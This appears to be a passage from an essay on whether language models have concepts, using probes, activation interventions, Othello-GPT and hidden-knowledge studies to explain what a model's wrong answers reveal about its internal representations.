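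Peacocke's standard suggests a follow-up to GPT-4o's poem. The model had written that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, and that "out" and "soft" don't. We could show it both statements and the finished poem, then ask whether the poem is ABAB. If it answers no, it can draw the inference and probably slipped when it filled the gap. If it keeps answering yes and can't give a reason, that would be stronger evidence that it lacks the concept than a long list of misclassified poems.

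## Looking inside the model when its answers are wrong

Suppose a language model, like Smith, answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. It may have nothing inside it that tracks carrying. It may have a state that tracks carrying but wrongly indicates that this sum has nothing to carry. Or the state may be right, but the model may fail to use it. The answer is 28 in all three cases, but the model would lack the concept of carrying only in the first.

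In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives a similar example about a driver. Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school, and she has never driven there from where she is. If she gets there, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or kept turning right in a neighbourhood where that happens to work. If she fails, she may still have a map, since roadworks could have blocked the way. To find out, we would have to check whether she has a map and whether it affects where she turns. Researchers with access to a model's activations can do both kinds of check on the model.

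### Reading a state with a probe

To find out whether the activations contain information about carrying, researchers could build a probe as follows.

1. They write several thousand sums and label each one "carry" or "no carry", depending on whether the ones column comes to 10 or more. Half the sums involve a carry.
2. They run the model on each sum and record the activations at one layer, just before the model answers.
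3. They train the probe to predict the label from the activations, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. They test the probe on new sums.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

P(carry) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>)

where h is the list of activations. Training adjusts the weights w, one for each activation, and the constant b.

The probe's score on new sums gives a minimum for how much information the activations carry:

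information ≥ uncertainty about the label − the probe's average loss

When half the sums involve a carry, the uncertainty about whether a given sum does is 1 bit. A probe that always assigned a probability of 50 per cent would have an average loss of 1 bit, which would be no evidence that the activations contain information about carrying. If the average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations contain at least 0.8 bits of that information. Information in this sense comes in degrees, whereas a signal carries information in Dretske's sense only if what it indicates is true. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that a looser notion than Dretske's could link information to representation more directly and still allow for misrepresentation.

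A probe can score well even if the model hasn't worked out the carry. The digits of 19 + 19 determine whether there is a carry, so activations that only stored the digits would contain this information too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a very mild assumption, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. It concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can. But a powerful probe could work out the carry from the digits itself, and we would then learn little about the model. Researchers who want to know what information the model could use therefore prefer simple probes. Yetman compares this to following clues in a scavenger hunt: if a child can follow them, you probably can too, but if only someone cleverer than you can, you may still be stuck.

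A simple probe can also detect the wrong property. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of an early Llama model. Yetman reports that the probes were between 72 and 97 per cent accurate, but did much worse on negated versions of the statements, in some cases worse than chance. They had apparently learned to detect something that usually accompanied truth. Yetman replies, correctly, that the activations still contained information about truth, if only indirectly. But this doesn't help much when the model's answer is wrong, because the model may make its errors in the unusual cases where the detected property doesn't accompany truth. Similarly, a carry probe might be detecting the size of the numbers. Researchers could check by testing it on 81 + 12, which has large numbers but no carry, and 15 + 16, which has smaller numbers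 and a carry.

### Harding's three conditions

Even if a probe reads the right property, the model may not use that information. A map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink its printers had, but a driver uses only the information about the streets. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore proposes three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property, and a test for each.

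| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about the property | A probe can predict the property in new cases |
| The model uses this information for its task | Removing the information makes the output worse in the expected way |
| The activations can misrepresent the property in a particular case | Correcting the information improves a wrong output in the expected way |

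The last two tests are interventions. To test whether the model uses information about carrying, researchers could start with 27 + 18, which it gets right. They would shift the activations in the direction given by the probe's weights until the probe could no longer detect whether there was a carry. The rest of the network would then run on the altered activations. If the model relies on the information, it should now give 45 and 35 similar probabilities. If it answers 7,000 instead, the researchers have probably damaged something else.

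Harding illustrates this with a model that has to continue "the man with the children". It first gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50 per cent each, that is evidence that the model was using the information. A change to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" is not, even if it makes the output worse.

The same activations usually carry information about many things, so an intervention can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Researchers might think they had removed only the information about whether "man" is singular, when they had also scrambled the information about which noun goes with the verb. Harding proposes training probes for these other properties and checking that their readings stay almost the same after the intervention. Researchers can't check every property, so the evidence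 is stronger when they have checked more of the plausible ones.

If an intervention has no effect, the model may still have been using the information. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down when a grease fire starts and lightning strikes at the same time. Preventing only one wouldn't have saved it. A network may likewise hold the same information in two places, so researchers have to remove each copy separately and then both together.

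Harding's example of possible misrepresentation is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. The model may have taken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, researchers would shift the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while leaving other information unchanged. If the explanation is right, the model should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. Similarly, if a model answers 28 to 19 + 19, researchers would shift the activations from "no carry" to "carry" and see whether the answer changes to 38.

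One weakness of this test is that researchers who intervene late in the network may simply be adding 1 to the tens digit of the answer, which is like writing the small 1 above Smith's sum for him. They could check whether the same change also affects other answers that depend on carrying, such as whether 19 + 19 is more than 30. Yetman similarly criticizes Harding for tying representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets between any two parts of the city, not just how they make one trip.

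Yetman also rejects the condition about misrepresentation. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost, while one whose map is right only about the highways will do well if they stay on the highways. Success and failure depend on how a representation is used as well as on whether it is correct, which is a good reason not to infer what a state represents from them alone. But finding out whether a particular mistake was a misrepresentation still requires a test like Harding's.

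### The board inside the Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on millions of games, recorded only as moves such as A4, E6 and B3. According to Yetman, the network's moves were legal up to 99.99 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained it again without a quarter of the possible games. It still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time in tests that included those games, so it can't have been relying only on memorised sequences.

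Li and colleagues then looked for the board in the network's activations. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and only the more complex, non-linear ones succeeded. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", depending on whose turn it was, and found that a linear probe was enough. The network has to predict moves for both players, so who owns a disc matters more than its colour. If researchers had tried only linear probes for black and white, they might have concluded that the network had no representation of the board.

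Nanda and colleagues also altered the network's board state, for example by changing a disc from "yours" to "mine". The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which shows that it uses this state. The altered state misrepresents the game, so a move that is legal on that board may be illegal in the actual game. To explain one of the network's rare illegal moves, researchers could read its board state at that point. If one wrong disc made the move legal on that board, they could correct the disc and see whether the network chose a legal move.

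Later work has supported the finding that linear probes can recover the board state from the network, but the network doesn't always use that state to choose its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the network often computes its next move before it computes the board. By then, almost every empty square is a legal move, so the network can do well without computing where the discs are. The Othello models in Vafa and colleagues' study likewise tended to rely on which moves were legal when they learned new tasks. So if a network represents the board but makes an illegal move, it may not have used that representation to choose the move.

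### Combining the state and the answer

The table shows what each combination of state and answer suggests.

| Internal state | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The model used the state, if changing it changes the answer | The model failed to use the state |
| Wrong | The model got the answer some other way | The model misrepresented the case, if correcting the state corrects the answer |
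| No usable state | The model used a shortcut or a memorised answer | The model probably has no representation of the property |

When a model answers 28 to 19 + 19, a probe can help show what went wrong. If the probe reads "carry", the model's internal state is right, but the model hasn't used it. A memorised answer may have interfered, or the model may be writing dialogue for a child who can't add. If the probe reads "no carry", the state matches the answer, because leaving out the carry gives 28, and changing the state to "carry" should produce 38. A "no carry" state wouldn't explain an answer of 41.

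Only the bottom row supports the claim that the model lacks the concept of carrying, and it is the hardest row to establish. Researchers would have to try several kinds of probe at several layers. They would also have to label the sums in more than one way, because the Othello board was hard to find with the wrong labels.

A probe's mistakes can look like misrepresentations by the model. Suppose that a model gets 980 of 1,000 sums right, and that the output of a probe for carrying differs from the correct label on 50 of the 1,000. The model must have got at least 30 of those 50 sums right. In some of these cases, the model may have misrepresented the carry in a state that it didn't use, but many could be the probe's errors. Even when the model gets a sum with a carry wrong and the probe's output is "no carry", this could be a coincidence. Correcting the state and checking whether the answer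 becomes correct helps to rule this out.

### Answers a model recognises but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often a model seems to contain an answer that it doesn't give. They asked three fairly small models, versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and used another language model to grade them. If the model never gave the reference answer, they added it to the list. They then calculated

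K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The researchers calculated K with several scores. The external scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of producing each answer, or of saying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe they had trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

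One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but B58 is also a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" one close to 0. The list had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma's probabilities put the right answer higher in only three of them, so K was 0.375, while the probe put it higher in all eight.

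On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. In 7.2 per cent of the questions, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1 per cent.

Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. Their probe read the model's activations after the model had processed the question together with a proposed answer. The results therefore show that the models could recognise some right answers when shown them, much as many people who can't remember who wrote a novel would recognise the author's name on a list. They don't show that the right answer was already present in the activations when the models gave a wrong one. Some of the 9 per cent may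 also be luck, especially for questions with few different wrong answers. If there were four, a probe that ranked answers at random would put the right one first a fifth of the time.

When the researchers chose the answer the probe scored highest out of the 1,000, accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have reached 32 per cent if the right answer had always been on the list. The models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the gap may be different in larger ones. The errors also concern facts, and a model that can't name the maker of a bus may still have the concept of a manufacturer.

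### Is the "horse" vector wrong about the cow?

Researchers often describe a state inside a network as a vector, a particular pattern of activations. Suppose an image model has a vector that is active for pictures of horses, and also for a picture of a cow at night. We want to say the model has mistaken the cow for a horse, but because of the disjunction problem, we can't show this by measuring how much information the vector carries.

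A researcher who looks for a vector that is active only for horses could reject the model's real horse vector because it sometimes activates by mistake, or could decide that it has several unrelated meanings. Harding's test doesn't solve this problem by itself, since whoever trains the probe decides that the correct label for the picture is "cow".

One reply is that concepts differ in the predictions they support. If the model fills in the dark parts of the picture with a mane and a horse's tail, it has taken the cow for a horse, and turning on a light would show the mistake. If it treats a plain brown coat and black and white patches as equally likely, its state may mean "horse or cow" rather than "horse".

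This is a good test, and researchers can strengthen it by activating the vector and seeing what the model predicts. But someone could redescribe the predictions too, for example by saying that the state behind the prediction of a mane means "mane, or whatever cows have at night". Such redescriptions become less plausible as they multiply, though logic alone doesn't rule them out. With a text model, whether a false prediction is a mistake also depends on what function training gave the model's states, as it did with "Sydney".

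### Cappelen and Dever's doubts about interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model works by studying its internal states. Cappelen and Dever doubt that it can discover a model's beliefs or desires. They say that detecting an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a real mental state.

Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar. The speaker normally talks by using shortcuts instead, such as remembering a similar sentence and swapping some words, and the module occasionally checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. A researcher who examined the speaker's brain during a conversation would find only the shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever think that the speaker is still following the rules, and that this would be true even if the corrections came from a linguist or from other speakers.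 So a model may still be reasoning even if researchers can't find the steps of an argument inside it.

Cappelen and Dever use the example of a network that identifies animals to show that detection isn't sufficient. Researchers find that the image that most activates one of its neurons looks like a dog's snout, and they conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only a pattern of pixels, and it was the researchers who called it a snout. Cappelen and Dever add that if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, this wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

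A label proves nothing by itself, but an intervention can test whether the label fits what the state does. The Argentina example is convincing because nothing in the brain responds to the overall shape of the active neurons. If we could rearrange them into the shape of Brazil while keeping their connections and timing the same, your thoughts about Aristotle wouldn't change. But when Nanda and colleagues changed the state labelled as one disc in the Othello network, the network's predictions changed to fit the new board.

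Yetman describes a similar result from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024, researchers found a pattern of activations linked to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised it to ten times its original value, Claude mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't, and even said that it was the bridge. The pattern might represent the words "Golden Gate Bridge" rather than the bridge itself, and we need a theory of content to decide which. Cappelen and Dever accept that interpretability results could support conclusions about content when combined with philosophical argument.

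Some researchers prefer to start from behaviour, but behaviour is ambiguous too. They claim that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with the early chatbot ELIZA but survives with current models. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) object that better performance could just make the illusion stronger, and they think we should also consider how the systems are organised inside.

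The example of the grammar module also supports looking inside, at least when we want to explain errors. Suppose the speaker says "The keys to the cabinet is missing". This is a mistake because it breaks the rules, even though the speaker didn't consult them. To find out why the speaker made it, we would have to examine the shortcut they used, which may have matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet".
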